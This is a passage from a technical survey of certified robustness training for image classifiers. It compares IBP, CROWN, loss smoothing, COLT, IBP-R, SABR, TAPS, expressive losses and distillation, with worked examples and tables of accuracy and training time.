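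Lee and colleagues also designed a relaxation with bounds about as tight as CROWN-IBP's but with many slopes set to zero, which makes g smoother. Its error was 70.92%, the lowest of the four. This result supports their explanation better than the comparison of existing methods does, because they changed the smoothness deliberately. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind the explanation assumes a continuity that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP don't have.

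### Smoothing the loss over the weights

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, changing the shape and keeping the tight bounds should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian. The average has no jumps, and its local minima are shallower. The noise must have the right size, because too little leaves the jumps nearly as they were and too much flattens the loss until it no longer shows where the good weights are. The noise affects only training, so the finished network and its certificates are deterministic.

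Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss at 128 pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves the weights towards the lower losses, without needing a gradient of the bound. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights, which takes much less computation. But RGS can't remove the jumps as true smoothing does, because those gradients contain no information about them.

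They first used CNN3, a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and certified every network with the same complete verifier. This removes the concern that each network had been certified only with the relaxation used to train it. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Images and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
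| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

IBP gives the best result in every row when training uses ordinary gradients, but CROWN does when training uses PGPE. Part of this reversal comes from IBP getting worse. PGPE explores at most 128 directions at a time in a space of thousands of dimensions. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, unlike the ordinary runs. CROWN with PGPE beats the best ordinary-gradient result only at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, smoothing made even CROWN slightly worse.

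RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same schedule and starting weights as ordinary training. On MNIST at 0.1, it raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%, so adding noise to the weights does not always help. Because RGS can't smooth out jumps, the improvement suggests that sensitivity was CROWN's larger problem in this setting.

The effect was largest on a network with only 1,100 weights, again on MNIST at 0.1. CROWN certified 68.47% with ordinary gradients and 85.00% with PGPE, compared with 82.46% for IBP. Ordinary gradient training couldn't use α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower bounds for each batch. PGPE could, and certified 85.15% with it.

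### Larger networks and larger radii

Balauca and colleagues then used CNN5, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights, to compare CROWN with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP is a later method that mixes IBP bounds with adversarial attacks. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with a dash where they report no result.

| Training of CNN5 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.36 | 29.12 |
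| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 53.16 | – |
| CROWN with RGS | 54.91 | 25.25 |
| CROWN with RGS, started from the IBP network | – | 29.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.81 | 29.62 |

At 2/255, the tighter bound trains the better network on this architecture. CROWN beats IBP by 7.8 points without any smoothing, and RGS adds 1.75. The main obstacle to using tight bounds here is computation. Based on the reported time per epoch, CROWN with RGS needed roughly 350 card-hours, whereas MTL-IBP needed about three and certified only 1.1 points less. RGS only doubles the computation needed for training. Most of the remaining difference comes from CROWN itself, which was too computationally demanding to run on CNN7.

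On the same hardware, a larger network trained with bounds that take little compute does better than a smaller one trained with tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN7 reached a certified accuracy of 55.99% with plain IBP and 63.24% with MTL-IBP. Tight bounds make better use of the weights, however. A wider CNN5 with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% with CROWN and RGS, more than plain IBP reached on a CNN7 with 17.2 million.

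Researchers are still developing tighter relaxations for verification, which doesn't require recomputing the bounds at every training step. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) tightens the ReLU triangles by also tracking products of selected pairs of neurons, but uses this to verify networks rather than train them. De Palma's 2026 training method combines IBP bounds with attacks.

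At 8/255, smoothing was not enough for CROWN to match IBP when trained from scratch. CROWN with RGS finished almost four points lower, but it finished slightly above IBP when it started from the finished IBP network. Poor optimisation could explain this, since training reached good weights from one starting point and missed them from the other. Balauca and colleagues instead suspect that a large radius leaves many more neurons unstable, so a network needs strong regularisation before a verifier can handle it, and CROWN's bounds don't regularise enough.

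The two-neuron network shows how a looser bound can train a better network. When x₂ had an adjustable weight a, the IBP limit was 0.2 − a, so training reduced a and made the network easier to certify. CROWN's limit is 0.2 for every a between 0 and 1, so training on it doesn't change a. In such a case the tighter loss is working correctly, and a better optimiser wouldn't change the outcome.

Poor optimisation is therefore a good explanation for why tight bounds failed on very small networks, where smoothing alone could raise CROWN above IBP, but it may be only part of the answer at large radii. Comparing the CROWN loss of the two 8/255 networks on the training images would help test this. If the network that started from IBP has the lower loss, training from scratch failed to find a better solution. If it has the higher loss, minimising the CROWN loss itself leads to networks that are harder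 to certify.

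## How do SABR and TAPS combine attacks with interval bounds?

Training on IBP bounds makes a network easy to certify, but it restricts the network even where it is already robust. Adversarial training restricts the network much less, but a verifier can then prove very little about it. From 2020 onwards, several groups tried to combine the two approaches by using an attack for one part of training and a relaxation for the other. SABR and TAPS, both from ETH Zurich, followed COLT and IBP-R and use plain intervals as the relaxation.

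### COLT: attacking inside a relaxation

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which trains a network in stages. The first stage is close to ordinary adversarial training, with PGD searching the ball around each image. COLT then freezes the first layer and computes a convex relaxation of the outputs that layer can produce from the ball. PGD searches this relaxation instead of the ball, and COLT trains the remaining layers on the points it finds. Each later stage freezes one more layer and repeats the process.

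Some points in the relaxation don't correspond to any image in the ball. When the attack picks one of them, the later layers still learn to classify it correctly. This helps with verification, because a verifier that relies on a relaxation also has to rule out errors at such points.

COLT's relaxation is a zonotope, which describes every neuron by a linear formula in a set of shared variables. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with the input region centred at (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, the zonotope keeps the formulas h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. An attack inside the zonotope can lower the margin only to 0.2, the true minimum, whereas an attack inside the IBP box could lower it to −0.8.

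On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% standard accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent results. But the method was slow. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original code took about 48 hours to train a five-layer network on one graphics card. The number of stages grows with depth, and each stage can have its own radius, learning rate and penalty weight. In the notes to their code, Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

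COLT also can't correct a layer after freezing it. If a later attack succeeds because the relaxation of the frozen layers is too loose, the gradient changes only the layers after them. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, regard this as COLT's main weakness, because training adapts the later layers to the looseness but never teaches the early layers to reduce it. That is slightly too harsh, since each stage of COLT penalises unstable neurons in the layer it will freeze next.

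### IBP-R: a penalty on unstable neurons

De Palma and colleagues kept the penalty and dropped the stages. Their method, IBP-R, trains the whole network at once with PGD, but lets the attack search a ball 1.6 to 2.1 times as wide as the one to be certified, so that the network is robust with room to spare. It then adds a term that makes verification easier. If IBP limits the input of a ReLU to the range from l to u, the term is

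½ · max(0, −l) · max(0, u),

summed over all neurons and multiplied by a weight. For an unstable neuron this is the area of the triangle that verifiers use to approximate a ReLU. An input range from −1 to 2 costs 1 unit, a range from −0.1 to 2 costs 0.1, and a range from 0 to 2 costs nothing.

The penalty therefore ignores the width of an interval as long as the neuron is stable. Both neurons of the two-neuron network are stable at a radius of 0.5, so the penalty would be zero even though IBP can't certify the point. CROWN can certify it, and IBP-R relies on that kind of verifier. De Palma and colleagues certified their networks using branch and bound with CROWN-type bounds, allowing up to 30 minutes per image.

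They also rewrote COLT in the same software to make the comparison fair. At 2/255, IBP-R certified 61.97% of the CIFAR-10 test images and COLT 61.88%, with standard accuracies of 78.19% and 78.37%. IBP-R trained in 2.6 hours and COLT in 8.5, so it had the same accuracy in under a third of the time. (De Palma and colleagues chose IBP-R's settings on the test images themselves, as was common in this literature, so its scores may be slightly flattering.)

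At 8/255, IBP-R certified 27.87% and COLT 28.73%, both well below the roughly 35% that Shi and colleagues had reached with plain IBP. Their CNN7 had about eight times as many weights as the other networks, and De Palma and colleagues expected IBP-R to catch up on a network of that size.

### SABR: a small box around the attack

SABR stands for small adversarial bounding regions. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) observed that the looseness of IBP's bounds grows with the size of the box it starts from. They therefore gave IBP a much smaller box for each training picture, placed where the loss is likely to be highest.

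1. Run PGD in the ball of radius ε around x and take the resulting point x*.
2. Choose the half-width of the small box, τ = λε. The subselection ratio λ lies between 0 and 1 and stays fixed throughout training.
3. Move x* inwards until no pixel value differs from x by more than ε − τ. The moved point x′ is the centre of the small box.
4. Pass the box of half-width τ around x′ through the network with IBP, put the resulting lower limits on the margins into the cross-entropy, and update the weights.

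Step 3 keeps the small box inside the ball. It moves each pixel value by at most τ, so the box still contains the point the attack found.

On the two-neuron network with λ = 0.2, the half-width τ is 0.1. The margin equals 2x₁ − 0.8 everywhere in the ball, so the attack lowers x₁ to 0.5, and changing x₂ has no effect. If the attack ends at (0.5, 0), moving this point inwards gives a small box centred at (0.6, 0), which covers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Both hidden neurons are then at least 0.4, so the lower limit on the margin is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.

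| Method | Lower limit on the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP on the whole ball | −0.8 | 1.17 |
| SABR with λ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |

For other values of λ, the limit is 0.2 − λ. At λ = 1, the small box fills the ball, so SABR is the same as IBP. At λ = 0, the box shrinks to a point, so SABR becomes adversarial training.

Training can adjust a, the weight on x₂. IBP's limit was 0.2 − a, and SABR's is 0.2 − λa. With λ = 0.2, reducing a raises SABR's limit only a fifth as fast as IBP's, and SABR's limit is already positive for every a below 1. A network trained with SABR can therefore keep a large response to x₂, which it may need for other pictures. But IBP can still certify the point only if a is below 0.2, so a verifier has to use tighter bounds for larger values of a.

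### Why a small box helps so much

In a real network the benefit can be larger than in this example because of the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's input interval is centred at −1. With a half-width of 0.5, the whole interval is negative, so the output is zero and has no width. With a half-width of 2, the input reaches 1 and the output interval is 1 wide. Doubling the half-width to 4 triples the output width to 3.

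Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width when the centres are more often negative than positive, meaning that −z is likelier than z for every positive z. Networks trained for certification do have more inactive neurons than active ones. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with IBP or SABR, the loss computed from the box grew roughly exponentially with λ. Shrinking the box to a tenth of its width can therefore remove far more than nine tenths of the excess.

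At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues made the boxes even smaller with ReLU shrinking, which multiplies IBP's output range for an unstable neuron by 0.8. For example, a neuron with input between −1 and 2 gets the range 0 to 1.6 instead of 0 to 2. This range is not a valid bound, because the neuron can output 1.9, but using it weakens IBP's pressure on the network. The shrinking applies at every layer, so its effect accumulates with depth.

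Without shrinking, SABR's loss would be sound if the attack always found the point with the highest loss, because the small box would contain that point and the IBP bounds on the box would cover it. But PGD can stop at a local maximum with a lower loss. If the attack on the two-neuron network had ended at x₁ = 1.5, SABR would have computed a margin of at least 1.6, when the true minimum is 0.2.

To see how often SABR's loss errs and in which direction, Müller and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST and computed the exact worst case for 100 images. They used mixed-integer linear programming, which is practical only for small networks. With λ = 0.1, SABR's estimates were usually closer to the exact values than estimates from IBP or a much stronger PGD attack, but they were often too optimistic.

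### Where to put the box

To test whether the attack matters or any small box would do, Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05, varying only the position of the box. The figures are percentages of the first 1,000 test images.

| Position of the small box | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD point, moved inwards (SABR) | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| PGD point, not moved inwards | 80.0 | 61.9 |
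| Point from a weak one-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Original picture | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Random position in the ball | 84.1 | 28.3 |

Without an attack, certified accuracy fell by more than half, but even a weak attack recovered most of the loss. Moving the point inwards seems unimportant, since letting the box stick out of the ball gave about the same result. Keeping SABR's box position but replacing IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds lowered certified accuracy to 56.7%, so the paradox of tight bounds persists even on very small boxes.

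The ratio λ controls the balance between accuracy and ease of proof. As λ fell from 1, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while the share of images that IBP alone could certify dropped quickly. The share certified by MN-BaB, a complete verifier from the same group, rose at first because the networks were more accurate, and fell only when λ became so small that even MN-BaB began to fail. On CIFAR-10, the best values of λ were 0.1 at radius 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255, so SABR is much closer to IBP at the larger radius.

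SABR's neurons seem to reflect the same compromise, keeping most of the stability of an IBP network and most of the activity of an adversarially trained one. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, 3.67% of the neurons in a SABR network were unstable, compared with 1.18% in an IBP network and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. On unperturbed images, 35.9% of SABR's neurons were active, compared with 26.2% for IBP and 36.5% for adversarial training.

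### TAPS: an attack on the second half of the network

SABR shrinks the input box and then uses IBP all the way to the output. TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) keeps the full input box but uses IBP only for the first part of the network. Mao and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor followed by a classifier. IBP propagates the whole ball of radius ε through the feature extractor, producing a box for the neurons at the split. PGD then searches this box for values that make the classifier give a wrong answer.

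The attack runs separately for each rival class and searches for the lowest margin against that class. These margins then go into the cross-entropy together, even if they occur at different points in the box. A single attack on the total loss would be simpler, but it can miss a rival class that beats the correct one. Suppose one point in the box gives the margins 0.1 and 0.1 and another gives −0.2 and 3. The cross-entropy is 1.03 at the first point and 0.82 at the second, so an attack on the loss selects the first, where the answer is still correct. Separate attacks find the margin of −0.2, where the answer is wrong. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, training with a single attack collapsed when there was only one layer of ReLUs after the cut, and it certified fewer images at the other cuts that Mao and colleagues tried.

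A small network shows how the two halves interact. Let z be a neuron at the cut and let the margin be

1.5 − max(0, z) − max(0, −z),

which equals 1.5 − |z|. Suppose that z really ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, but IBP puts it between −1 and 1 because the layers before the cut are loose. The true minimum of the margin is 0.9. IBP bounds each of the two ReLUs by 1, as if z could be 1 and −1 at once, and its lower limit is −0.5. An attack within the IBP box can only use one value of z at a time. It goes to 1 or −1 and finds a margin of 0.5.

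The remaining error of 0.4 comes from the part before the cut, where IBP allowed values of z that never occur, which makes TAPS too pessimistic. The attack after the cut can only err in the opposite direction, by missing the worst point in the box. For example, if PGD stops early at z = 0.8, it gives a margin of 0.7, which is closer to the true value. The two errors need not cancel, so TAPS overestimates the worst-case loss on some images and underestimates it on others.

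The position of the cut determines how much of the network TAPS bounds with IBP and how much it attacks. If only one affine layer (weights and biases, no ReLU) follows the cut, TAPS is the same as IBP. Each margin is then a linear function of the neurons at the cut, so its minimum over the box is at a corner. PGD finds that corner because the gradient is the same everywhere, and IBP computes the margin at the same corner. On the original two-neuron network with the cut after the ReLUs, the attack reaches h₁ = h₂ = 0 and gives −0.8, as IBP does. TAPS improves on IBP only when the attacked part contains ReLUs whose inputs depend on each other. If the cut is at the input, TAPS doesn't use IBP and attacks the images directly.

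### The gradient connector

TAPS was designed to train the feature extractor and the classifier together, which COLT could not do. The classifier's gradient is the usual one at the point that PGD found. The feature extractor outputs a lower and an upper bound for every neuron rather than that point, so its gradient depends on how the point would move if a bound moved. PGD has no well-defined derivative of that kind.

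The gradient connector supplies a substitute. For each neuron at the cut, let l and u be the IBP limits and ẑ the value that the attack chose. The obvious rule is to pass the whole gradient to a limit if ẑ lies exactly on it and nothing otherwise. But attacks often end inside the box. Then neither limit receives any gradient, and the feature extractor learns nothing from that neuron. The rule also reacts to tiny changes, because the gradient jumps from everything to nothing as soon as ẑ leaves the edge. Mao and colleagues instead let it fade with distance:

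share for the lower limit = max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l) / (c·(u − l)))

share for the upper limit = max(0, 1 − (u − ẑ) / (c·(u − l)))

The constant c sets how far a point can be from a limit of the box and still pass gradient to it. TAPS uses c = 0.5, so each limit receives gradient only from points in its own half of the box. In the example with limits −1 and 1 and an attack that ends at 0.8, the upper limit receives 0.8 of the gradient and the lower limit receives none. Training then lowers the upper limit, which tightens the box on the side where the attack succeeded. With c = 1, the lower limit would also receive 0.1 of the gradient, and training would push it downwards for no good reason. With c close to 0, this becomes the all-or-nothing rule.

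These gradients are invented, so they have to be justified by experiment. When Mao and colleagues varied c, the all-or-nothing rule gave clearly worse networks, and the networks fitted the TAPS loss best at c = 0.5.

### A more accurate loss is not enough

Mao and colleagues measured the errors on a small three-layer network, CNN3, for which they could compute the exact worst-case loss on all MNIST test images. They report that SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and that TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its low mean error was not just the result of large errors of opposite sign cancelling. Exact losses cannot feasibly be computed for CNN7, so nobody knows whether the factor of five holds for the networks in the main comparison.

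If accuracy of the loss were all that mattered, training on the TAPS loss alone should work best. In fact it certified very few images. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply it by the IBP loss:

L = L(TAPS) · L(IBP).

TAPS multiplies the IBP loss by the TAPS loss, so that each picture should have either a small IBP loss, which makes it easy to certify, or at least a small value of the more lenient TAPS loss. In practice, TAPS averages each loss over a batch before multiplying. This reduces noise but gives the two losses the same relative weights for every picture in the batch, so the choice between them no longer applies picture by picture. The gradient of the TAPS factor also counts w times as much as that of the IBP factor, usually with w = 5.

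The following MNIST networks, at a radius of 0.3, differ only in this balance. Accuracies are in percent, and the time is the verifier's average per image.

| Training loss | Standard | Under attack | Certified | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, w = 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Product, w = 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| Product, w = 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
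| TAPS alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

For the last two rows, the verifier got through only part of the test set in two days. The network trained on TAPS alone withstands attacks slightly better than the one with w = 5, so it may be just as robust, but the verifier can't prove it. Certified training has to produce networks that are both robust and easy to verify. Training on an accurate estimate of the worst-case loss only encourages robustness, so the IBP factor is included to make the network easier to verify.

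The attack can be weak. In the same setting, certified accuracy was 93.36% with a single PGD step, 93.62% with 20 steps and 93.46% with 100. This would make sense if the attack mainly serves to relax IBP's pressure on the later layers by a suitable amount.

The best cut also depends on the radius. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 56.14% with no ReLU layer after the cut to 61.56% with five of the six after it. At 8/255, one ReLU layer was best, with 35.10%, and adding a second lowered accuracy to 33.12%. Mao and colleagues suspect that poor optimisation caused the drop. The network trained with one ReLU layer after the cut also had the best TAPS accuracy when they measured it at the other cuts, so the networks trained for those cuts had not found the best weights for their own loss.

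### STAPS: both at once

SABR and TAPS relax IBP in different places. IBP's excess width builds up from layer to layer, so SABR tends to constrain the early layers too little and the late layers too much, whatever its box size. TAPS relaxes only the classifier, which is the part of the network after the cut. STAPS combines the two methods by finding an adversarial point with PGD on the whole network, placing SABR's small box there, carrying that box through the feature extractor with IBP, and attacking the classifier inside the resulting box. It also replaces the IBP loss in TAPS's product of losses with the SABR loss.

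The combination requires choosing both λ and the cut. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and one ReLU layer after the cut, whereas TAPS alone had worked best with five. A small box leaves less excess for the attack to remove.

### Why an unsound loss still gives valid certificates

The training losses of COLT, IBP-R, SABR, TAPS and STAPS can all fall below the true worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball, without using the small box or PGD points from training.

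If the training loss underestimated the worst case for some pictures, the network may be vulnerable to attacks on them, in which case no proof of robustness exists, or it may be robust but the verifier can't prove it in time. Either way, those pictures count as uncertified. An unsound loss can therefore lower certified accuracy, but it can't produce a false certificate.

Combining attacks with interval bounds shifts work from training to verification. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that IBP alone certified 53.54% of the test images and MN-BaB certified 56.14%. For the TAPS network with five ReLU layers after the cut, IBP alone certified 24.36% and MN-BaB certified 61.56%. More than half of the certificates for that network depend on a verifier much stronger than the bounds used in training. Such verifiers had improved greatly between COLT and TAPS,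 and without them the newer methods would have looked worse than IBP.

### The original results

Müller et al. and Mao et al. both trained CNN7 and certified it with MN-BaB. They took the other methods' scores from the earlier papers. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Images and radius | IBP | COLT | IBP-R | SABR | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
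| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 99.2 / 97.1 | – | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.19 / 98.39 | 99.15 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 97.3 / 85.7 | – | 98.75 / 93.40 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 98.53 / 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 78.4 / 60.5 | 78.19 / 61.97 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 79.76 / 62.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 51.7 / 27.5 | 51.43 / 27.87 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 52.82 / 34.65 |
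| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | – | – | 28.85 / 20.46 | 28.34 / 20.82 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

SABR was the first of these methods to do well at both radii on CIFAR-10. COLT and IBP-R were clearly better than IBP at 2/255 but clearly worse at 8/255. Progress at 2/255 after COLT was modest, as STAPS's certified accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than COLT's, with a network about eight times as large.

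The comparison with IBP overstates the newer methods' gains in certified accuracy, because the IBP scores came from certifying with IBP alone. When Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the published IBP network for 8/255, MN-BaB certified 35.30% of the images, compared with 35.25% for the SABR network. SABR's standard accuracy was about three points higher, at 52.00% against 48.94%.

Mao and colleagues trained their own IBP networks as a baseline and also certified them with MN-BaB. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the baseline reached 56.14% certified accuracy, which reduces SABR's lead from ten points to under seven. On TinyImageNet it reached 19.72%, which reduces TAPS's lead from almost three points to 1.1 and puts STAPS ahead by 2.4. Most of the real improvement in certified accuracy is at 2/255. Later tuning has changed all of these scores.

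The more accurate loss also did not always produce the better network. TAPS certified fewer images than SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and had lower standard accuracy in every row. At 8/255, SortNet, a network built from special neurons that limit how much the output can change, certified 40.39%, far more than any of the other methods. But it did worse than SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

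The training times below are in hours on a single graphics card. The cards differ, so only large differences in time are informative. COLT and IBP-R also trained much smaller networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, original code | 48 | 12 | – |
| COLT, rewritten | 8.5 | 2.9 | – |
| IBP-R | 2.6 | 1.6 | – |
| SABR | 7.1 | 7.3 | 57 |
| TAPS | 39 | 7.5 | 85 |
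| STAPS | 13 | 14 | 239 |

Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 with IBP on CIFAR-10 in about 2.6 hours. SABR adds eight PGD steps per image. TAPS runs its attacks only through the layers after the cut, so it takes five times as long at 2/255, where five ReLU layers follow the cut, as at 8/255, where only one does. TAPS also runs one attack for each incorrect class, which means 9 per image on CIFAR-10 and 199 on TinyImageNet.

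Certification with MN-BaB took another 46 hours for the TAPS network at 2/255 and 111 hours for the STAPS network. On TinyImageNet, training took the most time. The best STAPS network, with two ReLU layers after the cut, took ten days to train and was certified on 22.16% of the images. A version with one ReLU layer after the cut took four days and was certified on 22.04%.

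## What have later methods added?

SABR and TAPS combine attacks with interval bounds in fairly elaborate ways. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) showed that a weighted average of the two does about as well. In 2026, two methods added a teacher, a second network trained only to resist attacks.

### One number between the attack and IBP

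Let L(attack) be a picture's loss at the point the attack found, and L(IBP) its loss from the interval bounds on the whole ball. De Palma and colleagues call a training loss expressive if a single number α between 0 and 1 controls it as follows:

- At α = 0 it equals L(attack), and at α = 1 it equals L(IBP).
- In between, it never leaves the range between these two values, and it rises continuously with α.

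SABR meets this definition if its subselection ratio λ plays the part of α. The three new losses are simpler. CC-IBP, named after convex combinations, mixes the margins and computes the cross-entropy from the result:

margin = (1 − α) · margin(attack) + α · margin(IBP).

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, mixes the losses:

L = (1 − α) · L(attack) + α · L(IBP).

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

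L = L(attack)^(1 − α) · L(IBP)^α.

On the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.5, the attack finds the true minimum of the margin, 0.2, and IBP gives a lower bound of −0.8. With α = 0.2, CC-IBP combines these into a margin of 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.8) = 0.0.

| Method | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (here the true worst case) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.2 | – | 0.68 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
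| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.2 | – | 0.71 |
| IBP | −0.8 | 1.17 |

CC-IBP and SABR agree exactly here because both ReLUs stay active throughout the ball. The network is then linear on the ball, so the width of the IBP interval is proportional to the width of the box. SABR's box is a fifth as wide and has a fifth of the slack, and CC-IBP adds the same amount by giving IBP a weight of one fifth.

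CC-IBP and SABR no longer agree once a ReLU can change phase. In the earlier example, the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The true minimum is 0.5 and IBP gives −0.5, so CC-IBP with α = 0.2 gives 0.3. If the attack ends at x = 1, SABR with λ = 0.2 covers only the values from 0.6 to 1. The second neuron is zero on that whole box, so SABR gives 0.5, the true minimum. SABR gives 0.3 only when λ is raised to 0.6. The two methods therefore offer a similar range of compromises, but can need different values of α and λ to reach the same one.

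None of the ingredients was entirely new. CROWN-IBP had mixed two sets of margins, though both came from relaxations, and Fan and Li had added the attack loss to the IBP loss in 2021, using a specialised optimiser. De Palma and colleagues kept α constant during training and tuned it for each dataset and radius. In most of their experiments they used only a very weak attack, a single gradient step from a random starting point.

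### How much depends on tuning α

Like SABR's λ, α trades accuracy against ease of proof. The best α is larger for a less precise verifier.

The values of α that work can be small. In De Palma's 2026 experiments, CC-IBP used α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.003 on TinyImageNet, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A weight of 1% still matters because IBP bounds can be very large. If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and IBP gives −100, CC-IBP with α = 0.01 uses a margin of 0.98.

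De Palma also ran several of these losses in the same code, which most clearly shows how much the loss formula matters. Each cell gives the average standard accuracy, then the average certified accuracy, in percent, over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
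| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 54.22 / 35.06 | 41.20 / 26.37 |
| SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 52.34 / 35.16 | 41.13 / 26.46 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 / 60.84 | – | 41.10 / 25.95 |

The three expressive losses differ by at most 0.33 points of certified accuracy in any column, which is within the uncertainty of the averages. The choice of formula noticeably affects only standard accuracy at 8/255, where SABR is almost two points behind.

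Tuning matters much more than the choice of loss. SABR originally reached 20.46% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. When De Palma and colleagues tuned it, it reached 25.85%, and the best of their new losses, Exp-IBP, reached 26.18%. The better-tuned SABR therefore gained 5.4 points, and the new loss added 0.3. Other training details may have changed along with λ, so λ may not account for the whole 5.4 points. De Palma later found that CC-IBP had also used too large an α on TinyImageNet. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.003 raised certified accuracy to 26.53% in a single run, above Exp-IBP, and raised standard accuracy from 38.71% to 41.28%.

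IBP-R complicates the claim that expressivity is essential. Its loss is not expressive, because no setting turns it into the IBP loss, yet it comes within about half a point of the other methods on TinyImageNet. Earlier tests showed that it is far behind at 8/255. Both results make sense if the best compromise at small radii is close to adversarial training, which IBP-R can also approach, while the best compromise at 8/255 is much closer to IBP.

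De Palma and colleagues also found that, for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the α that most closely approximated the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give the best network. Experiments with TAPS had suggested the same.

De Palma again tuned on the test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

### Copying the features of a robust teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In certified training, the teacher is an adversarially trained network, which has higher standard accuracy. Distillation is usually used to compress a large network into a small one, but here both are normally a CNN7. The hope is that the student learns better image representations from the teacher while the IBP term in its loss keeps it verifiable.

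De Palma's method, CC-Dist, imitates the teacher's features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher sees the unaltered picture and produces a target tᵢ for each feature. For the student, CC-Dist computes the features at the attacked picture and the IBP limits on the features over the whole ball, and mixes them with the same α as in CC-IBP:

lowᵢ = (1 − α) · attackedᵢ + α · IBP lower limitᵢ

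highᵢ = (1 − α) · attackedᵢ + α · IBP upper limitᵢ

The penalty for each feature is the larger of (lowᵢ − tᵢ)² and (highᵢ − tᵢ)², where tᵢ is the target. CC-Dist adds up these penalties, multiplies the sum by a weight β, and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss. For the main experiments, De Palma fixed β at 5 divided by the number of features.

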